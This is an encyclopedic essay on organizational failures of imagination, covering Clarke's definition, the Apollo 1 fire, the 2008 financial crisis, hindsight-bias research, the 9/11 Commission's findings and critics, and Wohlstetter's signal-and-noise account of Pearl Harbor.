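# Failures of imagination: why organizations dismiss scenarios they could have considered

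## What counts as a failure of imagination

In writing about organizations, a failure of imagination is a failure to think of a possibility, or to take it seriously enough to examine it or prepare for it. Historians, economists, engineers and commissions of inquiry use the phrase to explain why an event surprised a government, a company or a space agency. Often someone inside the organization had already described the event, rehearsed it or warned of it. So the subject includes both why some possibilities never occur to anyone and why people set aside others that do.

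### The history of the phrase

Arthur C. Clarke gave the phrase an exact meaning in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book partly about why experts wrongly declare inventions impossible (foreword reproduced in Arsov, *Quotes*, 2025). He sorted bad predictions into two groups. A failure of nerve happens when forecasters have the relevant facts but will not follow them to their conclusion. One of his examples is Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print (chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus, *Arthur C. Clarke*, 2017). A failure of imagination happens when the decisive facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow that they might exist. Clarke's example was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who held that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, a generation before scientists began to work it out by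 analyzing starlight.

Later users of the term "failure of imagination" dropped Clarke's distinction between it and a failure of nerve. Much of the relevant information was already available in the three disasters below, so Clarke would probably have called them failures of nerve.

Frank Borman, an astronaut who sat on the review board for the Apollo 1 fire, often gets credit for applying the phrase "failure of imagination" to it, but he described the accident differently to Congress. The fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in January 1967, during a launch-pad test in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Borman told the House Subcommittee on NASA Oversight that none of the astronauts gave "any serious concern to a fire in a spacecraft" (*Investigation into Apollo 204 Accident*, 1967). When Representative Donald Rumsfeld questioned him, he limited this to the ground test, since crews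 had worried about fire in orbit and had studied how to fight it. The next day, he told the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences that he believed nobody in the test organization or the program office had considered the test hazardous, and called this "the unfortunate trap through which we fell" (*Apollo Accident*, 1967). Later in that hearing, he described the missing hazard classification as "a failure in the procedures and in management" (U.S. Senate, *Apollo Accident*).

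The failure was more exactly one of procedures and management. Floyd Thompson, the board's chairman, explained in the U.S. Senate's *Apollo Accident* that NASA's criteria for a hazardous test were based on rocket propellants. The same spacecraft had counted as hazardous in a vacuum chamber, because of the chamber, but did not meet the criteria on the pad with oxygen in the cabin. At least one outsider had come close to foreseeing the accident. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* quotes Ronald Newswald, who reviewed a 1966 volume on space chambers and thought the first space casualty would probably occur on the ground, though he had hazards other than fire in mind.

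The phrase "failure of imagination" entered official language with the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the attacks of September 11, 2001. In that report, *Foresight-and Hindsight* puts imagination first among four kinds of failure, ahead of policy, capabilities and management.

On a visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008, Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed that the credit crunch was on its way. The British Academy held a forum on her question in June 2009, and the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy sent her the answer in a letter dated July 22 (Besley and Hennessy, 2010, *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning*). In the letter, they wrote that the failure was "principally a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole (Besley and Hennessy, 2009, *The Global Financial Crisis*). But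 near the top of the letter, they also wrote, "Many people did foresee the crisis."

### Four stages of dismissal

The two statements are compatible if a warning can fail at more than one point. Suppose a riverside hospital keeps its backup generators in the basement. A flood bad enough to cut the town's electricity would also submerge the generators.

Perhaps nobody imagines a flood and a blackout happening together, because one committee writes the flood plan, another writes the blackout plan, and each assumes that the other's arrangements will hold. Anything that gets people to consider new combinations of events would help, such as a joint exercise or an outsider asking to see the basement.

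Now suppose an engineer does raise the possibility of a flood, and the planners judge it unlikely because the river has not reached the door in sixty years of records. They need a better estimate, not more brainstorming. A hydrologist might be able to provide one by working out what the river did before the records began.

A maintenance supervisor may have watched water seep into the building after storms and believe the danger is real, but keep quiet because the last person to criticize the building got no thanks for it. Or he may tell his manager, who leaves the warning out of the summary for the board. A hydrologist would not help here, but a reporting line that bypasses the manager might.

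In the last version, the warning reaches the board, and the members accept it but spend the money on a scanner instead. They have imagined the flood and believed in it. They lack a deadline and someone accountable for missing it.

Of the four hospitals that lose power, "failure of imagination" best describes the one where nobody thought of the flood. It fits reasonably well where the planners dismissed the idea without checking it. A newspaper might also use the phrase for the hospitals where the supervisor kept quiet or the board bought the scanner, but somebody there had imagined the flood. People who study these cases also separate unthinkable events, which nobody considers, from unpalatable ones, which people know about and avoid because facing them is costly or embarrassing. The board's flood is unpalatable, so exercises in creative thinking won't make it easier to face.

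Besley and Hennessy's letter has material for every stage. They wrote that nobody foresaw the exact form, timing or ferocity of the crisis. The Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England were among those who warned of the dangers, but most people believed that the banks had found clever new ways of managing risk. The letter says less about who spoke up and who listened, though it describes herding and a "psychology of denial" during a boom that was benefiting households, bankers and the Treasury. On action, it reports broad agreement that cleaning up after a bubble was better than trying to prevent one, and says that no single authority had jurisdiction over the connected imbalances.

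Given that list, "principally" looks too strong. The claim about imagination holds up best for how risk was calculated. One large bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers, yet most risk calculations covered only a slice of financial activity and left out how the slices could fail together. This resembles the case of the two hospital committees. Other economists rejected the diagnosis within weeks. The Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) called it tendentious and blamed a profession that had become arrogant, narrow and closed-minded. That places the fault in what economists would believe and listen to, rather than in what they could imagine. *Letter to the Queen*, a reply that the economist Hodgson drafted for a second group that August, also found the Academy's answer inadequate.

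### When dismissal is reasonable

No organization can prepare for everything its staff can think of, so setting a scenario aside is often the right decision. A simple rule shows when. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the event happens during the period the precaution would cover, L is the loss the precaution would avoid, and C is what the precaution costs.

Suppose that moving the hospital's generators upstairs would cost $2 million and prevent $50 million of damage if there were a flood in the next twenty years. The break-even probability of a flood over that period is 2 ÷ 50, or 4%. The board should move the generators if the probability is 5%, since the expected saving is $2.5 million, but not if it is 3%, since the expected saving is then only $1.5 million.

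Sixty dry years are not enough to tell whether the twenty-year risk is 3% or 5%, and the correct decision depends on which it is. Such a record would occur about 91% of the time if the risk were 3%, and about 86% of the time if it were 5%.

Investigating a scenario, however, usually costs far less than preparing for it. Suppose the board's 3% is an average of two possibilities: a one-in-five chance that the site is badly exposed and the risk is 10%, and a four-in-five chance that the risk is only 1.25%. A survey that settled which was true would change the decision one time in five, and each time the board would spend $2 million to avoid $5 million in expected damage. The survey is therefore worth about $600,000. If it costs $50,000, the board has no good reason to skip it, even though declining to prepare is defensible. The charge of failed imagination is therefore easiest to sustain against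 people who skipped an inexpensive investigation.

The rule is a simplification. It requires putting a monetary value on deaths, and it treats a loss twenty times as large as exactly twenty times as bad. An organization that the larger loss would destroy can reasonably reject that assumption. But the rule does show that if the true risk was 3%, the board was right to leave the generators alone, even if the flood then came.

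### Selection by outcome and hindsight bias

Investigators rarely see it that way, partly because they study dismissed warnings that were followed by disaster. If a thousand hospitals each dismiss a 3% risk of flooding, about thirty will flood. An investigator who visits those thirty will find an ignored warning in every file and may conclude that such warnings should be believed. Nobody investigates the 970 hospitals that ignored the same warning and stayed dry, or the places where somebody acted and prevented a disaster. Without those cases, nobody can say how often dismissal is a mistake, or whether the organizations that suffered disasters dismissed more warnings than the rest.

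Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overrate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied it for his doctorate, and he recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports three experiments with students in Israel.

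In Experiment 1, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups, mostly of 20 students or fewer, read the same passage with a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred. For three of those four groups, the sentence was false. Fischhoff ran the procedure six times, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students told that an outcome had occurred rated it likelier than students told nothing. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. The largest was for a British victory, which English-speaking students rated at 33.8% without the final sentence and 57.2% when it said the British had won.

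The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Hebrew-speaking students who knew no outcome gave it 4.28. Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. An old memo can likewise seem more important to people who know that a disaster followed.

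Experiment 2 tested whether people can correct for this. Eighty students learned an outcome and then had to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average inflation was still 9.2 points. In Experiment 3, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, much as an inquiry reconstructs what officials could have seen. Those who had learned an outcome overshot by an average of 8.7 points. Neither figure differed significantly from the original 10.8.

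Shifts of this size can reverse a verdict. In Experiment 1, telling people that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Doubling the odds on the hospital's 3% gives nearly 6%, which is above the 4% line, so an investigator with ordinary hindsight bias would condemn a correct decision. (This extrapolates to a lower probability than any Fischhoff tested, although he found a larger effect for less likely outcomes.) The Apollo hearings provide an example. When Senator Young suggested to Borman that hindsight showed negligence, Borman half agreed, then pointed to more than 3,000 hours of earlier testing in pure oxygen, which had looked like proof of safety before the fire.

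Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues reproduced Experiment 2 in 2021 with 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find the effect, and Seda's team concluded that the original has low replicability. The size of the bias in any particular inquiry is therefore uncertain, but the caution it calls for is easy to apply. A memo dated before the event proves that somebody conceived of it, but doesn't show whether a reader at the time could have picked the memo out from everything else on the desk.

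### The kinds of evidence

Official inquiries can compel testimony and open files, so they are good at establishing who knew what and when, but they work backward from the disaster. Historians working in the archives, often decades later, can recover more of the noise, the many reports that pointed to something else or to nothing in particular, and can judge how far the signals stood out from it. Researchers who study an organization's routine paperwork and meetings can trace how its members came to treat a danger as normal, but they usually study one organization at a time.

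Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who receives which warning and counts everyone, including those for whom nothing went wrong. They are the main way to test ideas such as groupthink, in which a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides realistic appraisal. However, the stakes are small and the participants are often students. Evidence on normalcy bias, the habit of reading signs of danger as ordinary, also comes from studies of how people respond to real warnings. Interviews with senior leaders provide their view of events, which they have reasons to remember favorably.

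Comparisons between countries include the ones that coped, and hindsight about a pandemic can't influence a preparedness ranking published before it. Hindsight is also less of a problem in the record of governments and AI companies facing surprises up to December 2026, because many of the warnings are dated and some of the outcomes are still open. Trials of countermeasures can show whether a method that gets people to imagine more also gets them to act.

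## The 9/11 Commission's finding and its critics

In late 2002, Congress and President George W. Bush created a commission to explain how nineteen members of al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's network, had hijacked four airliners on September 11, 2001, and killed nearly 3,000 people. Its ten members, five from each party, questioned Bush and his predecessor, Bill Clinton, and read secret briefings that historians would normally wait decades to see. In chapter 11 of their report, they move from narrating events to trying to explain what went wrong.

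The commissioners knew much more about American officials than about the attackers. Part of their account of the plot came from captured members of al Qaeda, and The New York Review of Books noted that the commissioners could not see the conditions in which the government held these men or investigate how interrogators treated them. The commissioners were also wary of hindsight. They quoted Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, on how clear a signal looks after the disaster, and asked themselves whether what seemed clear in 2004 would have meant anything to officials before the attacks.

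### The four failures

Under "imagination," *The 9/11 Commission Report* concludes that leaders did not grasp how many people al Qaeda might kill, but that several people had thought of the possibility that an airliner could be used as a weapon.

Their evidence on policy mostly concerns options that no president considered. According to the 9/11 Commission, officials in both administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan, where bin Laden had his sanctuary, as "practically inconceivable," and agencies never formally discussed one. The commissioners found no sign that anyone had offered Clinton a smaller deployment either. After al Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000, neither president retaliated before 9/11. "Inconceivable" is imprecise, since any general could picture an invasion. In the previous section's terms, an invasion was unpalatable, because it was far out of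 proportion to a group that had so far killed fewer than 50 Americans.

The Commission also found failures in capabilities. General Hugh Shelton, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, developed as many as 13 options for striking al Qaeda and recommended none of them. The CIA had little capacity to run paramilitary operations with its own people. The military command that guarded American airspace focused on aircraft arriving from abroad.

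The Commission report's section on management describes a December 1998 memo in which CIA director George Tenet told his officials, "We are at war. I want no resources or people spared in this effort." The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, believed the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought they were already doing all they could and believed it was meant for everyone else.

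The best-known missed chance also falls under management. In January 2000, the CIA watched al Qaeda operatives meet in Malaysia and learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa. It did not put him on the State Department's watch list until August 23, 2001. By then he had entered the country, obtained a California identification card in his real name and started flying lessons, according to *An Organizational View of 9/11*, the opening chapter of a book by the political scientist Amy Zegart. The commissioners doubt that watchlisting alone would have stopped the attacks, because al Qaeda adapted when some of its members could not get into the United States.

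The 9/11 Commission lists ten missed "operational opportunities." Six were failures to pass on a name or follow a suspect, and officials could have acted on any of these without imagining an airliner hitting a building. In the other four, someone had the information but did not see what it meant. The chapter discusses imagination first, but much of its evidence is about people who were not told what their colleagues knew.

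### "Imaginable, and imagined"

The idea of a suicide hijacking had been around for years before the attacks. Algerian hijackers who seized an airliner in 1994 may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995, an accomplice of Ramzi Yousef, the organizer of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, told Philippine authorities that the two had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998, American intelligence heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, and a month later it circulated a report of a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. Nobody could corroborate either 1998 report.

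The idea of suicide hijackings was slow to reach the people responsible for aviation security. In 1996, President Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to lead a commission on the subject. It consulted experts inside and outside government, but its report did not mention suicide hijackings. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone involved had thought of the possibility, although the Philippine authorities had heard a version of it in 1995.

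In 1998, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House under both presidents, chaired a paper exercise in which terrorists took over a Learjet on the ground in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Secret Service what they could do about it. The Pentagon's officials said they could scramble fighters from Langley Air Force Base but would need rules of engagement from the president, and no mechanism existed for getting them. The 9/11 Commission found that the exercise ended without a clear resolution. The right agencies failed to act even though they had heard the scenario and found a specific gap that a written procedure might have closed.

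In August 1999, the FAA's intelligence office wrote a paper on the threat of hijacking by bin Laden. Its analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the main scenarios but judged it unlikely. They called it "an option of last resort" because killing everyone on board would leave al Qaeda no chance to negotiate for the release of prisoners such as Omar Abdel Rahman, the "Blind Sheikh." The previous December, Clinton had received a briefing about a plan to hijack a plane to free Rahman.

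That reasoning is sound if al Qaeda wanted to bargain, but this was a weak assumption because the group had already used suicide truck bombs. The commissioners remark that analysts could have helped clarify what kind of dialogue al Qaeda wanted, and they found that the CIA had written no assessments of hijacking scenarios. The FAA paper is an unusually clear example of a failure to believe because it states why the scenario was considered unlikely. "Unlikely" may have been a fair estimate in 1999, so the easier criticism is that nobody checked the assumption behind it, though checking would have taken very little effort.

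The air defense exercise is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Someone at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) suggested an exercise in which a hijacked airliner came from overseas and crashed into the Pentagon. Planners dropped the idea early on, partly because it distracted from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea, and partly because they found it too unrealistic, which is again a failure to believe. But the scenario was invented to test command procedures and had no intelligence behind it. NORAD's planners also assumed that any such aircraft would come from abroad, leaving them time to identify it and send up interceptors, and did not consider a domestic flight.

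Others considered the danger but did not pursue it far. A trial attorney at the Justice Department, apparently on his own initiative, analyzed the legal problems of shooting down a hijacked American aircraft. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. The commissioners write that he "did not, or could not," get the wider problem of aircraft security onto the national agenda. Both cases are examples of dangers that some people believe in but that never get a proper hearing. Clarke testified that a warning would have been just one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports.

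### Missing estimates and a warning of "hundreds"

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgment by the American intelligence agencies, and it can start an argument across the government because both Congress and the White House notice it. The July 1995 estimate on terrorism was good. It predicted attacks inside the United States and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. Over the next two years, the agencies learned that bin Laden ran his own organization, which had its own commanders and chose its own targets. The six-page update in 1997 left this out. It mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda. The agencies completed no further estimate on terrorism before the September 11 attacks.

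John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, told the commissioners that the output of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center "dramatically eclipsed" anything a new estimate could have contained, but conceded that most of its 30 to 40 analysts' work concerned intelligence collection. Tenet himself had seen the gap and approved a strategic assessment branch, whose chief started work on September 10, 2001. An annotated copy of the 9/11 Commission's chapter fairly criticizes it for never explaining why nobody wrote a new estimate, though an official inquiry may find that much harder to establish than the fact that none was written.

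The intelligence agencies arguably did better than this suggests. Responsible Statecraft (2021) notes that their annual public assessment in early 2001 named bin Laden's group as the leading security threat to the country, and calls their work a strategic success and a tactical failure. But a ranking does not show how big a threat is. In a note to National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice a week before the attacks, Clarke described two schools of thought. One held that al Qaeda was a nuisance that killed a score of Americans every 18 to 24 months, and that existing policy might be about right. The other saw it as the "point of the spear of radical Islam." Someone in either camp could have ranked al Qaeda first. An estimate would have made the two camps debate the question, but the 9/11 Commission found that nobody called for one. The missing estimate was therefore mainly a failure to raise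 a belief that some officials already held.

In the same note, Clarke asked Rice to imagine the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans. The commissioners observe that he did not write "thousands," and they treat this as a sign that even the most alarmed official had underestimated the scale. This suggests a failure of imagination, but the evidence is thin because it rests on one word in one memo. Hundreds of deaths would already have been several times the number of Americans al Qaeda had killed, and officials who were not alarmed by that prospect might not have been alarmed by thousands. Clarke had also asked in January whether al Qaeda was a "first order threat," and he still had no answer by September, which a higher estimate would not have changed.

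### Making imagination routine

The commissioners did not want agencies to depend on imaginative people turning up. They called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination," and they thought that the government already knew how. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had spent decades working out how to avoid another surprise attack, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. The 9/11 Commission reduced their methods to four steps:

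1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. For the most dangerous possibilities, identify signs that would give the preparations away.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Adopt defenses against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least something that triggers an earlier warning.

Nobody took these steps for aircraft. Analysts at the Counterterrorist Center never worked through such an attack from al Qaeda's side, an exercise known as red teaming. The commissioners believe that if the analysts had, they would soon have hit the main difficulty, finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. That would have suggested signs to look for, such as possible terrorists taking lessons on large jets or trying to buy flight simulators, and the CIA could then have asked other agencies to report them.

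In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that bin Laden could be training people at American flight schools. In August, the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. Tenet and other senior CIA officials received a briefing on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly," but the news had no effect on warning because nobody had decided beforehand that flying lessons mattered. Several people had imagined terrorists crashing a plane into a target, but no analyst had worked out what al Qaeda would have to do first. The lack of this red team analysis is probably the chapter's best example of a failure to conceive.

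The reconstruction is simpler than the real task would have been, since the commissioners knew which attack to consider. A team starting in 1999 would also have had to work through boats, truck bombs and many other kinds of attack, each with its own list of signs, and the report from Phoenix would have competed with all of them for attention. Agencies had applied these analytic methods to al Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which was a defensible place to start. Still, thinking through the aircraft scenario would have taken only a few analysts and some time, and the value of doing so doesn't depend on whether agencies later made such exercises routine.

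Other observers thought that the emphasis on imagination could mislead. Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, testimony to Congress on the limits of imagination, calls for more of it but adds that intelligence also depends on good judgment, patrolling the streets and putting resources in the right places. In the 1998 exercise, for example, Clarke imagined the scenario, but there was still no procedure for authorizing fighters when the meeting ended.

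### Could anyone have prevented it?

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, thought the Commission had expected too much. Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, quotes the paradox at the center of Posner's argument, that a surprise attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker is weak and the plan looks unlikely to work, because the victim discounts such a plan. There are also far more possible attacks of this kind than promising attacks by strong enemies, so nobody can guard against them all.

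The previous section's rule for when a precaution is worth its cost shows the strength of this argument. Suppose analysts can list 500 equally likely ways for a small group to attack, and there is an even chance that the group will use one of them in the next ten years. Each method then has a probability of 0.1%. If an attack would do $50 billion of damage, a precaution that stops only one method is worth buying if it costs less than $50 million. If the precaution against each method cost more than that, a government would be right to turn down all 500. It would still have an even chance of being attacked by a method it had considered and dismissed, and after an attack, attention would go to the memo about that method.

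The 9/11 Commission concedes some of this. It reports Clarke's admission that his policy advice would not have prevented 9/11 even if the government had adopted it at once, and it accepts that an expensive change in NORAD's posture would have been "a tough sell" before any such attack.

But the argument assumes that each precaution stops a single method, and most precautions against hijacking work against several. The commissioners list changes that a serious look at the scenario could have suggested, including longer no-fly lists, searches of passengers flagged by the screening system, air marshals on domestic flights and stronger cockpit doors. All of these also work against hijackers who want hostages, and the government had received intelligence about that kind of hijacking in 1998. Only new instructions to crews really depended on imagining a suicide hijacking, because airlines had trained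 crews to expect a different kind. Posner's paradox is a good defense of officials who failed to predict the method, but a much weaker defense of those who left aircraft open to hijacking in general.

In *Remaking Domestic Intelligence*, Posner wrote that the FBI "turned in the most lackluster performance of any agency" before the attacks. He cited its refusal to seek a warrant to search Moussaoui's laptop, its neglect of the Phoenix report and its assignment of only two analysts to bin Laden. This criticism does not contradict his main argument, since an agency can perform badly at a task it would probably have failed anyway, but it does mean that he thought some of the failures were avoidable.

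Posner compared intelligence to baseball, where a batter who gets a hit three times in ten is a star. Moskowitz (2006), in *Uncertain Shield*, a review in the CIA's journal, replied that nobody knows what a good average for intelligence would be, so people expect perfection by default. This is again the problem of selection by outcome, since nobody can work out an average from an inquiry into one disaster.

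The chapter does contain one useful comparison, between December 1999 and the summer of 2001. In December 1999, Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings, and an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. For a few weeks, information reached local police and airport managers who had not seen it before. The 9/11 Commission credits this sharing, along with existing public worry about computer failures at the millennium. In the summer of 2001, Tenet and Clarke's group tried hard to raise the alarm again, but most of the intelligence stayed secret and FBI field offices apparently noticed nothing unusual. One good month, helped by an alert customs agent, cannot prove that 9/11 was preventable. But the same agencies had responded better to the same enemy eighteen months earlier, which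 is hard to reconcile with the view that the government could not have done better.

### Organization as the cause

Zegart attributes the CIA's delay in watchlisting Mihdhar to the agency's organization rather than to a failure of imagination. The CIA had never routinely watchlisted members of al Qaeda. For forty years it had followed Cold War procedures, in which keeping foreign terrorists out of the country was a low priority, and one employee told congressional investigators that even the special bin Laden unit was not responsible for watchlisting. *An Organizational View of 9/11* traces such failures to a culture that resisted new tasks, promotion rules that rewarded the wrong work and a structure in which nobody could match resources to priorities. The FBI declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, but on September 11, 2001, only 6% of its personnel worked on it.

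Zegart (2007) also responds to the suspicion of hindsight in *9/11*, where she describes spending two years tracking every unclassified recommendation for intelligence reform between 1991 and 2001. She found 340, from a dozen studies. Agencies and Congress fully implemented 35, mostly suggestions to study a problem further, and took no action on 268 (79%). Of the 340, 84% concerned information sharing, teamwork among agencies, the setting of priorities or human intelligence, much the same weaknesses that investigators identified after the attacks.

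Zegart's count is better protected against hindsight than most evidence about 9/11, because the studies came first and she counted all of them, whether or not they looked prescient later. But a consultant could complain of poor information sharing and muddled priorities in almost any large bureaucracy, and there is no figure for how many such recommendations other departments adopt. If 10% is normal, the count reflects government in general and does little to explain why this attack succeeded. Each rejection is also treated as a mistake, though some of the 340 recommendations may have been bad ideas. The political scientists Joshua Rovner and Austin Long challenged her account of a failure to adapt in a published exchange, *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Zegart, Rovner and Long, 2006). Dahl notes in *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* that not all experts accept organization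 as the main cause.

Her disagreement with the commissioners is largely one of emphasis. In chapter 11, they too describe the missed opportunities as symptoms of a government that could not adapt, and they compare its agencies to hospital specialists who order tests with no attending physician in charge. Organization also explains some of what they call failures of imagination, since analysts who spend most of their time on collection will not produce a red-team study. It explains less about the FAA paper. The FAA analysts had collected the available reports and written down the right scenario, but they set it aside because of what they believed about al Qaeda's aims. Better organization would not obviously have changed their minds.

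### Whether the remedies fit the diagnosis

The most prominent of the Commission's 41 recommendations was a national intelligence director above the head of the CIA, a post Congress created in December 2004. In an article also titled *The 9/11 Commission Report*, Falkenrath (2004), a former homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, praised the report's historical chapters but argued that the recommendations were not based on those chapters' analysis of events. The title of Long and Rovner's (2005) article on the Commission and the reform, *The Perils of Shallow Theory*, suggests a related complaint.

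The proposal's history gives Falkenrath some support. Rovner and Long (2015), in *Did the New Spooks on the Block Really Fix U.S. Intelligence?*, note that reformers had wanted a single office with power over intelligence budgets, personnel and operations for decades before they got one. CIA's *Evolution of Intel Reform* likewise describes the reform as part of a long struggle between the agency and the Pentagon. Since the proposal existed long before 2001, it cannot have been deduced from that year's events, though Zegart could answer that reformers had proposed it for so long because the problem already existed.

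The criticism is stronger for the failure of imagination than for the failure of management. Tenet's declaration of war achieved little partly because he could not control the budgets of the agencies he was supposed to lead, and a director with real budget power is an obvious response. But a new layer of management does not make an analyst more likely to plan an attack from the enemy's side, and Posner warned that centralization works against competing analyses, which are one way for an unpopular idea to survive. The reforms also fit the domestic failures only loosely. The 9/11 Commission found the most serious weaknesses in the domestic agencies, yet, as Posner objected, it rejected a separate domestic intelligence service on the ground that its other reforms would make one unnecessary. An article from the Hoover Institution concedes that the main reforms did not necessarily follow from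 the lessons of 9/11 but defends several of them anyway, which is reasonable because a reform can be worth having for reasons its sponsors did not give.

### Blame

Before the report came out, the Commission's chairman, Thomas Kean, a Republican and former governor, sounded ready to hold people responsible. Opinio Juris' *Some Initial Thoughts on Posner and Vermeule* (2007) quotes him telling CBS News that the attack "was not something that had to happen" and that certain officials "simply failed." The final report makes no such judgment. Falkenrath objected that its discussion of the four failures does not identify the officials responsible or explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks.

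Some critics have suggested that the Commission's conclusions were shaped by politics. According to Moskowitz, Posner thought that a politically clever commission had blamed the intelligence agencies to avoid digging into the records of a Democratic and a Republican administration, and that pressure for unanimity had turned its recommendations into a compromise. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* similarly charges that the Commission's leaders put maintaining good relations with victims' families and avoiding partisan splits ahead of accuracy. Others approved of the Commission's restraint in assigning blame. In the Jamestown Foundation's *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a former CIA officer praised the narrative for avoiding scapegoating, and Zegart regards blaming individuals as a fallacy that hides the organizational causes.

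The commissioners name officials more readily in this chapter than their critics imply. They report that Shelton opposed firing expensive missiles at training camps, that Defense Secretary William Cohen backed him, and that Clarke protested to Rice about foot-dragging a week before the attacks. But they avoid judging the decisions they describe, and their finding about imagination helps them do so. Early in the chapter, they set a test. If leaders understood how grave the threat was and that their policies were unlikely to remove it any time soon, "then history's judgment will be harsh." A few paragraphs later, the commissioners report that both presidents said they understood the danger, but conclude that neither fully understood how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon. Under the commissioners' own test, that conclusion spares both presidents the harsh judgment.

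The conclusion may well be correct, since nobody has produced a memo in which either president considers the possibility of thousands of deaths and decides to wait. But the Commission inferred it from the "character and pace" of their policies, and leaders who understood the danger but judged the drawbacks of every available response too great would also be expected to move slowly. Shelton's 13 rejected options and the unanswered attack on the *Cole* fit that explanation at least as well.

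## Historical studies of surprise attacks

Historians of older surprise attacks can often study the attacker's side as well as the defender's. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) shaped the field and influenced Fischhoff's work on hindsight. Wohlstetter worked for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the American military. According to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, she finished the book five years before it came out, but the National Security Agency barred publication until the Kennedy administration reviewed the manuscript and found that it drew entirely on public documents.

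### Signal and noise at Pearl Harbor

When Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on December 7, 1941, American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. To explain why these messages had not helped more, Wohlstetter distinguished signals from noise, terms she set out again in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), an article comparing the attack with the Cuban missile crisis. A signal is a clue that points to an action or to an adversary's intention to take it, and noise is the irrelevant or contradictory reports that tend to hide it.

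In the fall of 1941, American codebreakers intercepted messages in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu about ships in Pearl Harbor. Tokyo was asking about other ports too, and most officials expected Japan to strike toward Southeast Asia, so the messages seemed less significant then than they do now. Roberta Wohlstetter observed that accounts of the attack tend to lose the irrelevant information first, which leaves the warning signs looking "stark and preternaturally clear."

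Noise explains less about the lack of precautions in Hawaii. Jensen's *An Analysis of Failure* quotes the 1946 report of the congressional committee that investigated the attack, which found that everyone had admitted an attack on Pearl Harbor was possible. But officials thought a Japanese move to the south was probable, so they watched for that and took few or no precautions at Pearl Harbor. On November 27, 1941, the Navy Department had sent the fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, a "war warning" with orders to deploy defensively. The warning led to very little action, and nobody in Washington checked whether the orders had been carried out.

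SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes at length from the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Wohlstetter's book. Schelling thought planners tended to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A contingency they have not considered seriously looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously. This reasoning is circular, and they never estimate a probability.

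In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, Schelling wrote that the danger was "a poverty of expectations," a fixation on a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely, and not a lack of skill in reading signals. *Pearl Harbor*, Northridge's article in the CIA's journal, also treats belief as the main problem and blames national stereotypes and wishful thinking. Wohlstetter, who put more emphasis on noise, partly agreed. She wrote that signals are especially hard to hear when people are listening for the wrong one, and that Americans had underestimated the risks Japan was willing to take. Noise explains well why Americans failed to learn the target and date of the attack, but not why they did so little about Pearl Harbor when it was already on the list of possible targets.

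### Why a true warning can look weak

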